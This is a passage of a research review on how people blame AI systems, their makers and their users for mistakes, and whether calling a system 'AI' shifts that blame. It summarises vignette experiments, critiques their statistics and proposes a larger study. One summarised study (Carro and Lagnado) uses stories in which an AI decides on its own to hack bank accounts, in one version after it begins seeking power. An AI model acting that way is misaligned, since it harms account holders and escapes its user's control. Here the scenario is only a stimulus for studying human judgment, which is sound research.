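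The researchers explain the Twitter result by saying that people see more agency in a system that learns, hold it more responsible, and therefore think worse of the company. They measured neither agency nor responsibility in that experiment. In the Fiat Chrysler experiment, each point of agency people saw in the source went with 0.39 points more responsibility, and each point of responsibility went with a company rating 0.28 points lower. Through that route, a point of agency went with a drop of about 0.11 in the company's rating. But agency also went directly with a rating 0.31 points higher. On balance, people who saw more agency liked the company more, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. These are correlations from a different story, so they don't refute the explanation, but they leave the Twitter result without a well-supported one.

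Participants' answers about the source of the error also don't fit a simple interpretation. On a seven-point scale of how human the source was, those who read about algorithms rated it 4.49, compared with 4.79 for machine learning algorithms and 5.06 for employees. People apparently saw humans behind the mistake in all three cases. The rating for machine learning did not differ reliably from either of the others.

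The Twitter result is compatible with Candrian and Scherer's finding that participants trusted a learning "AI" more than a fixed "algorithm" after a bad forecast. Someone may expect a learning system to improve and keep using its forecasts, but still think badly of a company that let such a system choose what people read.

Organisations are not always blamed less when a machine rather than a person makes the mistake. In the first study of *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), 299 people, nearly all of them in the United Kingdom, held a hospital more responsible after an error by an AI alone (an average rating of 5.80) than after one by staff alone (4.67). The Twitter experiment found the opposite order. The hospital stories compared AI with people and included no version with a plain "algorithm", so it is unclear whether the word "AI" contributed. Given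 these conflicting results, a city could not count on looking better by attributing its mistakes to a machine.

### Changing the description without changing the harm

A few researchers have kept the harm the same and varied how they described an AI. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, people in four countries judged someone called Robin, who had used either a standard large language model or a personalised one to produce a blog post full of harmful disinformation. Blame for Robin did not differ reliably between the two models in the United Kingdom, the United States or Singapore. In China, people blamed Robin 0.34 standard deviations more for using the personalised model, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for three other variables.

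These null results are weaker evidence than they look. In the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, each version had only about 75 readers. With groups that small, the researchers had an 80% chance of finding a difference only if it was at least about 0.45 standard deviations. They could easily have missed the modest effect that a single word might plausibly have. Also, "personalised" describes a real feature of the model, so even a positive result would not have isolated the effect of the label.

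Hou and colleagues also found that human-like wording barely changed responsibility ratings, but their participants read a general description rather than a story about a mistake.

### Names that change what the overseer does

A system's name can also influence events before an error occurs. *What's in a name?* surveyed drivers about five driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver has to keep supervising. For every behaviour in the survey, drivers were more likely to believe it was safe while the system was on if the system was called "Autopilot". Responses to the other four names differed less from one another.

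The survey didn't ask about blame, but it suggests that a system's name can affect blame by changing how people use the system. Suppose a driver hears "Autopilot", looks away from the road and hits somebody. He was careless, but the company's choice of name contributed to his carelessness. An observer could reasonably blame the company more than if it had sold the same system under a duller name. A vignette experiment would miss this effect if it changed only the system's name and kept the driver's behavior the same.

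Officials who check a decision system's output could be influenced in the same way. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI, and measured how the experts revised the score. Chacon and colleagues also measured whether a name changes how far people follow advice. If the city's vendor had sold its system as "AI" and the supervisor had trusted it more for that reason, the name would have helped to cause the refusal. A researcher testing whether people then blame the vendor would have to include the sales pitch in the story, because readers cannot blame a vendor for a name they don't know it chose.

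### An experiment that would settle it

Every reader in the missing experiment would learn the same facts about the refused tenant and the supervisor with forty seconds per case. Every version of the story would give the same error rate, perhaps two wrong refusals in every hundred, because some readers might otherwise assume that an AI makes fewer mistakes than a program. No version would give a technical cause, because readers might blame different people for a faulty line of code than for a misleading pattern in past data.

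The researchers would then independently vary the system's name and the story's description of how it works, which makes six groups.

| What the story says about the technique | Called a "computer program" | Called "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| It applies rules that people wrote | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| It learned from past decisions | Group 5 | Group 6 |

Comparing Groups 1 and 2 shows how the label, including whatever readers infer from it, affects people who know nothing else about the system, as is usual for newspaper readers. Comparing Group 3 with Group 4, and Group 5 with Group 6, shows what the label adds once readers know the technique. Comparing Group 3 with Group 5 shows how much the technique matters when the name stays the same. If Matthias is correct about control, readers would be right to respond to that difference in technique.

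Both names would be true, or nearly true, in all six groups, because a neural network is a computer program and some rule-based systems have long counted as AI. "Statistical model" doesn't fit in the table because it would be false of a rule-based system. Researchers could test that name by adding a seventh group that reads about a weighted formula called a "statistical model" and comparing it with another group that reads about the same formula called "AI".

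The questions could follow those of Lima and colleagues, who asked participants how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company using it each deserved. A city version would add the supervisor and the tenant, and would ask participants afterwards who could have foreseen and prevented the refusal. These answers would show whether any change in blame came with a change in beliefs about control. Asking how much blame a machine deserves may suggest that it deserves some, so the researchers should leave that question out for a random half of participants. If the supervisor's rating is the same in both halves, the question did not shift blame away from the supervisor.

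The experiment would need to be larger than the existing ones. In the study by Longin and colleagues, ratings of Alex had a standard deviation of about 50 on a 200-point scale, equivalent to 25 on a 100-point scale. If the smallest change in the supervisor's blame worth detecting is 5 points on the 100-point scale, or 0.2 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 5-point difference in the label's effect between two techniques would take about 800 people in each group, because the difference between two effects is estimated less precisely than either effect alone.

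To conclude that the word "AI" hardly matters, the researchers would have to show that the whole plausible range of the effect lies within 5 points of zero, not just fail to find a difference. That would take a similar sample size, around 430 people per group if the true effect is zero.

One story would not be enough, since people may judge a benefit refusal differently from a missed tumour. Goulas and colleagues made some of their wrong scores too harsh and others too lenient. A city version could do the same by having the system refuse an eligible tenant in one story and pay an ineligible one in another. The set-up also works in other settings. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) gave an AI agent, an autonomous drone and a human pilot the same choice of whether to launch a missile strike that might kill a child. However, the "AI agent" and "autonomous drone" differ in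 more than name, because the drone has a body and the agent may not.

The pattern across the table would matter more than any one comparison. Suppose the supervisor's average blame is 70 in Group 1 and 60 in Group 2, but does not differ between Groups 3 and 4 or between Groups 5 and 6. The word "AI" would then be lowering her blame only because readers guess at how the system works, and a journalist could remove the effect by adding a sentence about the technique. If her blame fell by 10 points in every row, the word itself would be lowering it, and explaining the technique would not remove the effect. If her blame differed between rows but not between columns, people would be responding to how the system works and not to what it is called.

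## Which parts of a description move blame: learning, independence, human qualities or explanations?

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but researchers have separately tested several features that a reader might infer from the word "AI". A reader may suppose that an AI decides for itself, has something like a mind, learned its rules from data, or makes decisions nobody can explain. If adding one of these features to a story changes blame, the word "AI" could do the same, provided it brings that feature to mind.

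### Independence

Independence has the largest measured effect on how much people blame the machine. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people in Britain and the United States read about a user and an AI system that hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and the AI decided to hack. In the third, the AI began to seek power after dealing with the user and hacked the accounts because it reasoned that money would increase its influence. Just over 50 people read each version and rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100.

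| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

The AI did the same thing in every version, but readers blamed it 26 points more when it had chosen the method. Giving it a goal of its own did not add to the blame, even though an AI that seeks power is more alarming than one that takes a bad shortcut. Readers seem to have cared only about whether someone had told the AI to do the harmful thing.

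The user's 37-point drop is harder to interpret, because the user's own conduct also changed, from ordering a crime to making an innocent request. If a human accountant robbed a bank, a client who had only asked him to make money would also look much less guilty than one who had ordered the robbery. So the drop doesn't show that a machine's independence reduces the blame on the people around it. In the last two versions, where the user did nothing obviously wrong, the user's blame stayed the same however independent the AI was.

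Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. The human received about 87 points of blame when following the AI's orders and about 94 when choosing the method. Choosing the method added only 7 points for a human, compared with 26 for the AI. A likely reason is that people assume a human can refuse an order, so they already see obeying as a choice. They don't assume this about a machine, so its description can affect their judgment more.

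Another of their studies changed only how the story described the system. As before, the user asked for money and the AI chose to hack, but the story now split the AI into a language model that planned the steps and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. Blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, while the two parts of the system received 70 and 79. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding a second part to blame didn't automatically lower the user's rating. When the user had ordered the hacking, splitting the system made hardly any difference.

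This is close to a large label effect, but there are two reasons for caution. Carro and Lagnado compared separately recruited groups, with average ages of about 38 and 45, instead of randomly assigning people to the two descriptions. The longer story also spelled out each step the system took, which may have made the user's request seem less important. If the result holds up, a city that describes its benefit system as a chain of modules could make its supervisor look less blameworthy without changing anything she did. People also blamed the user less when the story mentioned a developer who had skipped security tests, but they blamed the AI about as much as before.

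A hacked bank account is also very different from a refused benefit. The AI in these stories committed a crime on purpose, whereas the city's system made a mistake while doing its assigned job. In the path model of blame, people ask different questions about intentional and unintentional acts, so the 26 points may not carry over to the tenant's case.

### Names, hobbies and verbs

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) described AI systems in much more human terms than any journalist would. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status staff first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that censored important news, or both. Some read a plain description, while others read, for instance, that the vaccine AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. All of them then rated how far each party was at fault, from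 1 to 7.

| Party | Plain description | Human details |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 |
| Programmers | 5.78 | 6.13 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 |

Only the increase in blame for the AI was statistically significant, and no human party was blamed less. Even when the AI was described as having a dog and a favourite film, its blame rating was about half the company's.

The hobbies may not account for all of the increase. In the plain vaccine story, the university used a program to determine the order of the queue, while in the other story "Tay determined" it. The machine in the second story was therefore more human and also seemed to act on its own.

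In Joo's next experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that it was called Tony, played the guitar, was aware of its situation and could make intentional decisions. This time, participants had to divide the responsibility among five parties. The humanlike AI received 10% and the plain AI 6%, while the company received 23% when the AI was humanlike and 29% when it was plain. Joo suggests that companies might use a human-seeming AI as a scapegoat.

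The evidence for that is thin. Because the shares had a fixed total, a rise in the AI's share had to lower somebody else's, and the earlier experiment, which had no fixed total, found no such fall. Joo also used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.09 for both the AI and the company, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-tailed test is especially hard to justify for the company, because Joo had not predicted which human party would benefit.

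Giving a program a human name may be enough to make its errors more damaging to a company's reputation. Srinivasan and Abi told 372 people that an investment firm's customers had lost money because of an error by a "financial algorithm program", by a "financial algorithm program Charles" or by a financial manager. Attitude to the firm averaged 4.25 out of 7 for the unnamed program, 3.74 for Charles and 3.63 for the manager. Participants could also donate some of a possible $5 bonus to a food charity through the firm. They offered an average of $2.05 after the unnamed program's error, $1.60 after Charles's and $1.57 after the manager's.

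The firm came off better when it blamed a program than when it blamed an employee, but it lost that advantage when the program had a human name. This experiment is one of the cleaner tests in this literature because the researchers preregistered it and the stories differed by a single word. But the gap of 0.51 points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.96, so the true effect could be tiny. The researchers also didn't ask whom people blamed. Some participants may have found it tasteless to give a friendly name to software that had lost people's savings.

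Journalists are more likely to vary the verbs they use for a system than to give it human traits such as hobbies. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tests whether making the AI the actor in a sentence changes how people assign responsibility. The study analysed answers from 122 students at the University of South Carolina who had read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose medical advice put several people in hospital and led to a death. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, a recommendation for the cure "was generated by" Dr. A.I.

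On a scale from 1 to 100, the AI's responsibility averaged 49.9 in the first version and 49.1 in the second, so the wording made no difference overall. An effect appeared only when the researchers accounted for the students' self-reported experience with AI. Less experienced students held the AI more responsible when the wording made it the actor, while more experienced students tended to hold it less responsible. Chance alone would produce an interaction that strong about one time in 30. Even the "more experienced" students had little experience, since half of the whole group rated theirs at 10 out of 100 or lower.

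Petersen and Almor also conclude that making the AI the actor leads people to hold its company less responsible, and that this effect was greater among more experienced readers. But in the simple averages, the company was rated slightly more responsible when the AI was the actor (72.1) than when it wasn't (69.3). Their conclusion comes from a model in which the effect of the wording varies with experience. The "main effect" in such a model describes readers at only one level of experience, so it is weak support for a claim about everyone.

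The two versions differ in content as well as grammar. Only the first calls the advice an error, and only the second mentions that the company designed the system and supplied its data. In terms of the path model, the wording may have changed whether readers noticed a violation and whom they thought had a duty to prevent it. In the study by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording had no meaningful effect on responsibility.

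Wording may also move responsibility from one human to another. In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait produced with machine learning for $432,500, and its publicity gave the algorithm much of the credit. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described a similar project to about 320 people. Some read that the AI was a tool used by a human artist, and others that it was a kind of artist itself. The second group held the AI and the technologist who had created its learning algorithm more responsible, and the artist who used it less responsible.

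The pattern was similar whether the work sold at a prestigious auction or drew a fine for breaking copyright law. Participants who read about an AI artist also assigned less of the prize money or fine to the human artist and more to the technologist. If the same thing happened in the tenant's case, describing the city's system as an agent would move responsibility from the supervisor who used it to the company that built it. However, Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their second description combined human-like language with more independent behaviour, so they can't say which mattered. People may also judge a wrongly refused benefit differently from the copyright breach in their story.

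Changing an adjective seems to affect blame less. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people a short text about either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then three stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park and steer. They expected people to blame the "trustworthy" AI less. Blame averaged 3.50 on a five-point scale for the "trustworthy" AI and 3.52 for the "reliable" one, and the 95% interval rules out a difference of more than about 0.14 points in either direction. This null result is much more informative than most in this field, though both groups read the word "AI" throughout.

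### Does a perceived mind explain these effects?

A popular explanation is that some descriptions make people see more of a mind in the machine, which makes it seem a more suitable target for blame. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The human details Joo gave the AI raised ratings of its mind from 2.31 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale, and its fault rating rose by a similar amount. In a separate survey, Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for AI misconduct in cases based on real incidents. Each extra point of perceived mind was associated with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI, which received about 8% on average.

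Srinivasan and Abi supported the same explanation with a mediation analysis, a method that estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In their Fiat Chrysler experiment, people saw less agency in an algorithm than in employees and held it less responsible. Once the researchers accounted for agency, the difference in responsibility was no longer reliable.

Mediation analysis can't establish that agency caused the responsibility ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned only the source of the error, not how much agency people saw in it. Someone who tends to give high scores would rate both agency and responsibility highly. The researchers also report that participants rated the company before answering questions about agency and responsibility. If people blame first and justify it afterwards, as some psychologists think, the answers about agency might be part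 of the justification.

Other results from the same researchers weaken the explanation, because attitudes changed without a clear change in how human the source seemed. The name Charles worsened attitudes to the investment firm but hardly changed how far people thought the source of the error was a human (4.26, compared with 4.15 for the unnamed program). Similarly, people thought worse of Twitter when its error came from a machine learning algorithm than when it came from a plain algorithm, but did not see the machine learning algorithm as significantly more human. These questions were crude, though, because a participant can be certain that Charles is software and still think it has more of a mind than a program without a name.

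Dorsch and Deroy found that people who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that such systems care about our well-being, but they didn't blame the AI more or less. The definition participants read said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so some may have been repeating it. Even so, making an AI seem kinder apparently isn't enough to make people blame it more.

Whether people already know who caused the bad outcome also matters. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 Japanese participants play a game for money with a human, a small robot and a computer. In each round, the two players chose whether to ask for more money or give it to their partner. The researchers had fixed the partners' choices in advance and made up an average reward that nobody would reach. Participants then said how much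 they or their partner had caused the disappointing result and how responsible each was for it.

People who thought the robot was more capable of thinking and planning were less inclined to see it as the cause of their loss, relative to themselves. People who thought it was more capable of feeling held it more responsible. Kawai and colleagues found neither relationship for the computer, although they had told participants that both machines ran on artificial intelligence from the same university. Unlike the computer, the robot had a face, nodded and said hello.

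These correlations come from a small group, so they can only suggest how perceived intelligence might work. It may have opposite effects at different stages. When nobody knows who made a mistake, people may assume that a clever machine got it right. After they learn that the machine was wrong, its cleverness may make it seem more blameworthy. If so, a city's use of the word "AI" could at first make people suspect that the tenant had filled in her form badly, and lead them to blame the system more only after a journalist had traced the error to it.

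Whether people believe a machine can be a proper target of blame may matter more than any particular mental quality. Participants in the studies by Lima and colleagues were divided on this. A statistical model that included the reasons people gave for their ratings explained 44% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 3% without them. This comparison overstates the importance of the reasons, since people wrote them to justify the same ratings the model was predicting. Still, participants disagreed sharply about whether to blame the machine, even though nobody in these studies had described it as having a name, a hobby or feelings.

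### Learning

Lima and colleagues also tested directly whether learning matters. In the last of their three studies, 538 people read about a hospital that used an AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first. The system gave low priority to a patient with symptoms of a heart attack or kidney failure. Some participants also read that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer.

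The extra sentence had no significant effect on blame for the AI, its developer or the hospital. It also barely changed what people believed about the developer's control, accounting for about 1% of the variation in their answers. The researchers judged that the manipulation had failed and dropped it from their main analysis. That was sensible for their purposes, because they wanted to know whether people blame a more autonomous machine more, and participants didn't see this machine as much more autonomous.

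Matthias's responsibility gap depends on the idea that the developer of a learning system no longer controls what it does. Readers who were told that a system had taught itself evidently didn't draw that conclusion. They may have reasoned that somebody still chose the training data and decided that the system was ready for use. Or they may have assumed that any "AI" learns, in which case the description added little. Comparing a learning "AI" with one that follows hand-written rules would distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers compared the learning AI with one whose workings the story didn't explain.

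The Twitter experiment is still the main evidence that learning matters, but it measured people's attitude to a company. The two results are compatible because people could think less of a company that hands decisions to a learning system without blaming anyone differently for a particular mistake.

### Explanations

It might seem harder to hold anyone responsible for a machine's decisions when nobody can explain them, so some scholars hope that systems which give reasons will help people identify the humans at fault. Lima and colleagues tested this in all three studies, with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, the AI rejected Taylor's application for a software job and either gave no reason, said that she lacked experience, or said that she was a woman.

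When the AI gave an ordinary reason for its decision, this did not change how much people blamed the AI, the developer or the company that used it. A discriminatory reason increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. The two hospital studies had similar results, although in one of them people blamed the AI slightly less when it gave an ordinary reason than when it gave a discriminatory one. Across the three studies, discrimination had almost no effect on blame for the AI.

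The first study used reasons that no employer would admit to. The third added a more realistic case, in which the system considered a patient's race when assessing kidney disease, as some doctors have done. People found this about as unfair as open discrimination against women and reacted similarly.

People also blamed developers and users for different things. Discrimination mattered most for the developer's blame, and in the hospital studies the patient's death mattered most for the hospital's. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it can control, since a developer decides how a system reaches its decisions and a hospital decides whether to rely on it. This explanation fits the path model's emphasis on duty and capacity.

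An explanation therefore seems to affect blame when it reveals that someone did something wrong. If the city's letter had said that the tenant's income was above the limit, people would probably have blamed the city about as much as if it had given no reason. If the letter had said that the system marks down single mothers, they would have blamed the city and the software company more. The studies gave one-sentence reasons, so they don't show how people would respond to a full account of how the system worked.

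These results also make it less likely that "AI" shifts blame by making the system seem mysterious. People who were given no reason for a decision did not excuse the humans. But every version of the stories called the system an AI, so the results don't show whether people would have expected more of an explanation from a "computer program".

### Which of these features does the word "AI" carry?

A feature can explain a label's effect on blame only if the label makes people think of that feature and the feature itself changes blame. The table compares the evidence for each step, using ratings collected by Langer and colleagues for the first step.

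| Feature | Does "AI" suggest it more than "computer program" does? | Effect on blame when researchers varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Somewhat, if lower ratings for human control are a guide | Large increase for the machine; unclear for the people |
| Human qualities | Yes, though most people still deny that AI has a mind | Modest increase for the machine; mixed results for the people |
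| Learning | Probably, but the ratings don't isolate it | None found in the one direct test |
| Lack of explanation | At most slightly, if complexity is a guide | None found, unless the explanation reveals unfairness |

Randomised experiments support the claim that a machine's independence and human qualities affect how much people blame it. But the evidence that these effects occur because people perceive a mind in the machine comes largely from correlations and one mediation analysis.

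Of these parts, human qualities have the best evidence for linking the word "AI" to more blame for the machine. In Langer and colleagues' ratings, "AI" scored 0.63 points higher than "computer program" for human-likeness, about 16% of the length of the scale. Joo's invented biographies raised perceived mind by 0.72 points, or 12% of a longer scale, and the AI's fault rating by 0.67 points, or 11%. If the word "AI" had a similar effect in a real story, the machine's blame would rise, very roughly, by 10 points out of 100. That estimate is probably too high, because Joo also made the AI the actor, and because people's impressions of a term are a poor guide to how they judge a system in a particular case. Joo's experiment gives no reason to expect people to blame the supervisor less.

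Independence could affect blame more, but its connection to the word "AI" is weaker. Langer and colleagues left independence out of their scores, so the ratings don't show whether readers take "AI" to mean a system that chooses its own grounds for a decision. In the tenant's case, the city may have set the income limit and the software may only have applied it. Readers who hear that "an AI" refused her could think the system also set the limit, and a journalist could prevent that by saying who set it.

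## Are machines blamed more or less than people for the same mistake?

The experiments on independence, human qualities and learning mostly compared one machine with another. Many more experiments compare a machine with a person who does the same thing. These experiments can't directly show the effect of the word "AI", because a person and a machine differ in far more than their names. In some of them people blame the machine less than the person, in others more, and in others about equally. If the names researchers gave their machines explained these conflicting results, the experiments would be indirect evidence of a label effect.

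### The average difference

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human partner or a machine that performed equally well, such as a chatbot, a robot or a virtual character. They combined 468 results from 146 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise results. In the twelve studies that measured responsibility, people attributed less of it to machines than to humans, by an average of 0.51 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.72). With a gap of that size, the average person rating the machine gives a lower score than about 70% of those rating the human.

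The results behind this average vary widely, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 82% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true gap in a new study could be anywhere from 1.2 standard deviations less responsibility for the machine than for a person to 0.2 more.

The gap depended partly on the method. It was 0.63 in nine online studies, where people only imagined dealing with the machine, and 0.19 in three laboratory studies, where they dealt with it in real time. The laboratory gap could easily be zero, but three studies are too few to tell.

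The average is also a poor guide to what newspaper readers would think of the tenant's case. Participants in these studies were the machine's partners, not onlookers, and each dealt with one partner at a time, so there was no supervisor or city to share the responsibility. The average also combines credit for good outcomes with blame for bad ones, so it would show less responsibility for machines even if people blamed them as much as humans and only refused to praise them.

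The meta-analysis also did not test whether the results depended on what experimenters called the system. Zhou and colleagues counted a system as an "agent" if it filled a human role, whatever its technique. Some agents ran on hand-written rules, and hidden human operators controlled others. The researchers did test whether many other features of the studies affected the results, including whether the agent had a physical body.

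### One driver or two

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, found that how much people blame a machine depends on who else is involved. In their first study, 786 Americans read about a car with two drivers, each either a human or a machine. The first drove, and the second monitored and could take over. In one story, the first driver was on a safe course, but the second took over and killed a pedestrian. In the other, the first driver was heading for a pedestrian and the second failed to step in.

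Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver deserved blame and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because they did not differ significantly. When only the second driver made a mistake, a machine that wrongly overrode a human was rated about the same (84) as a human who wrongly overrode a machine (87). The table shows the average ratings when both drivers made a mistake.

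| First driver | Second driver | Rating of first driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

Participants rated each partner's blame separately rather than dividing it between them. They rated a machine's blame 10 to 15 points lower when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine. Humans received about the same ratings with either kind of partner. People therefore blamed drivers more than their automated cars because they blamed the cars less than usual, not because they blamed the drivers more. Beliefs about skill do not explain the gap, because participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent.

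In a second study, some of the 779 participants read about cars with only one driver. A human who failed to avoid a pedestrian scored 75.7, and a fully automated car that did the same scored 75.6. The comparison is imperfect because half the participants rated the car and half rated its manufacturer, and the researchers pooled their answers. A passenger who had no control over the automated car still scored 33, so even a moderately high score may not mean that people think someone did anything wrong.

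In a third study, the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. When neither driver swerved to save the five, the human's rating was only 3 to 5 points higher than the machine's. The clear gap in the other studies may appear only when everybody agrees that the driver made a mistake.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared blame for a human and a machine that were each driving alone. In two studies, 198 and 317 participants read five or six stories in which either a human or a machine made a mistake and crashed. They blamed the machine more in both studies. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but in the opposite direction to the average from Zhou and colleagues.

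The stories varied in difficulty, from simple situations to more complicated ones and, in the second study, unusual ones, such as having to make an illegal move to get past a stationary vehicle. People blamed all drivers less for mistakes in harder situations. They thought the same situation was harder for a machine than for a human, but still blamed the machine more.

Franklin and colleagues considered whether people blamed machines more because they expected them to drive better. This seems unlikely, because participants said a mistake was more likely when a machine was driving. Franklin and colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard even while doubting that they can meet it. Their data support this only weakly. People who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

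These results may be compatible with those of Awad and colleagues, who found that people blamed a lone human and a lone machine equally for a simple failure to avoid a pedestrian. In the second study by Franklin and colleagues, the gap in blame was unclear in simple situations and appeared only in unusual or complicated ones. People may excuse a human's mistake in a difficult situation more readily than a machine's. But the first study by Franklin and colleagues found a gap in simple situations too, so this explanation is uncertain.

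### Accidents and discrimination

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) describes dozens of experiments with 5,904 Americans, each of whom read about the actions of either a human or a machine. Participants judged how harmful, intentional and morally wrong an action was, and in some cases who was responsible, but the researchers did not ask about blame.

In one scenario, a driver or a driverless car swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. People judged the driverless car's action as more harmful, more wrong and slightly more intentional than the driver's. The driver in this scenario made no obvious mistake, unlike the driver in the stories by Awad and colleagues.

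In another scenario, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can save half of them for certain, or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. When the gamble failed, people judged the algorithm much more harshly than the politician, although they saw the two decisions as equally intentional. They also preferred the politician when the gamble succeeded. When either chose to save half the town, people judged the two about equally.

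The pattern reversed in stories about discrimination. In one, an audit finds that a company's new manager, or its new algorithm, never selects Hispanic candidates even when they are as well qualified as the others. Other versions involved African American or Asian candidates, and similar stories covered university admissions, pay and policing. In every story, people saw the human as acting more intentionally and as more responsible. In several cases, especially in admissions and pay, they also judged the human's action as more wrong or harmful, but these differences were fairly small.

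Hidalgo and colleagues explain these results by arguing that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome. A driver who swerves to avoid a tree means no harm, so people forgive him. They assume that a manager who never hires Hispanic candidates means to exclude them, so they judge him harshly. People neither excuse a machine in the first case nor condemn it as harshly in the second. But in the researchers' own analysis, differences in perceived intention explain most of the gap between judgments of humans and machines for unfairness, but not the gap for physical harm.

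In the tenant's case, whether a clerk or a machine drew more blame would then depend largely on the kind of error. Readers might forgive a clerk more readily than a machine for counting a one-off payment as monthly income, because they might see it as an honest slip. They would probably judge the clerk more harshly than a machine for turning down a series of single mothers, because they would suspect prejudice.

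People may also expect humans and machines to act differently. Hidalgo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a runaway train will kill four miners unless a human or robot diverts it towards one. People blamed the human for diverting it and the robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, non-significant effect in the same direction, so this difference in expectations may be small.

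### Knowledge, wrongness and blame

People might blame a machine less because they think it doesn't know what it is doing. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) tested this with 513 Americans, who read about a farm manager called Jarvis using a fertiliser that pollutes the local groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence" that could take its own decisions. The scenarios also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and whether people fell ill as a result.

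Participants attributed knowledge of the pollution, and a desire to cause it, about equally to the employee, the company and the robot. They seemed to mean this literally, because when they could say only that Jarvis "had information", they were no more inclined to choose that weaker phrase for the robot. They also judged the robot's action about as wrong as the employee's.

Nevertheless, participants blamed the robot less than the employee in three of the four versions, all but the one where Jarvis knew nothing and nobody fell ill. The company received about as much blame as the employee, so people don't seem to reserve full blame for individual humans. The gap between the robot and the others was clearest when people fell ill. When Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants thought the robot knew somewhat less than the employee did, which may explain part of that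 gap.

People blamed the robot less when it caused illness than when it did not. Stuart and Kneer suggest that a serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. This would fit the lower ratings that machines received beside a human driver in the study by Awad and colleagues. But the evidence is weak, because each version had only about 43 readers, and the effect was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

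Lima and colleagues also found that the answer depends on which kind of responsibility people are asked about. In their bail experiments, people agreed about equally that an "AI program" and a human judge had caused a bad outcome, deserved blame for it and should compensate those harmed. But they were more likely to say that the human had the task, the authority, the skill and the duty to do the job properly. When a decision turned out well, they praised human decision-makers considerably more than AI ones, but praised human and AI advisers about equally. An average that combines praise with blame could therefore make it look as if people blame machines less than they do.

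The finding of equal blame calls for some caution, because people were reluctant to blame either the program or the judge. Blame and liability received the least agreement of all the kinds of responsibility in the questionnaire. If a released defendant commits another crime, most people presumably blame the defendant, which leaves little room for a difference in blame between the program and the judge. People agreed most strongly that the program and the judge should both justify their decisions.

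### When the predictions are identical

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) came closest to changing only a few words between groups. In the study, 179 people saw the same ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. Some read that the predictions came from a "credit analyst" and others from a "statistical model". Four reliable applicants were wrongly predicted not to repay. For some participants all four were women, and for the rest they were two women and two men.

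Participants rated the model as less accurate than the analyst (by 0.27 standard deviations), less fair (0.33), harder to understand (0.41) and less suitable for use by their own bank (0.53). The ratings barely differed until they saw the first error. This suggests that a mistake damages a machine's reputation more than a person's, although the researchers did not ask about blame.

Mok and colleagues also conclude that people punish a model more than a human for biased errors. After the first error, the gap in perceived fairness between the model and the human was 0.43 standard deviations and significant when the errors affected only women, but it was not significant when they affected men and women equally. This difference in significance does not show that the two gaps differ. Across the four questions, the gaps after unbiased errors ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, and each version had only about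 45 readers.

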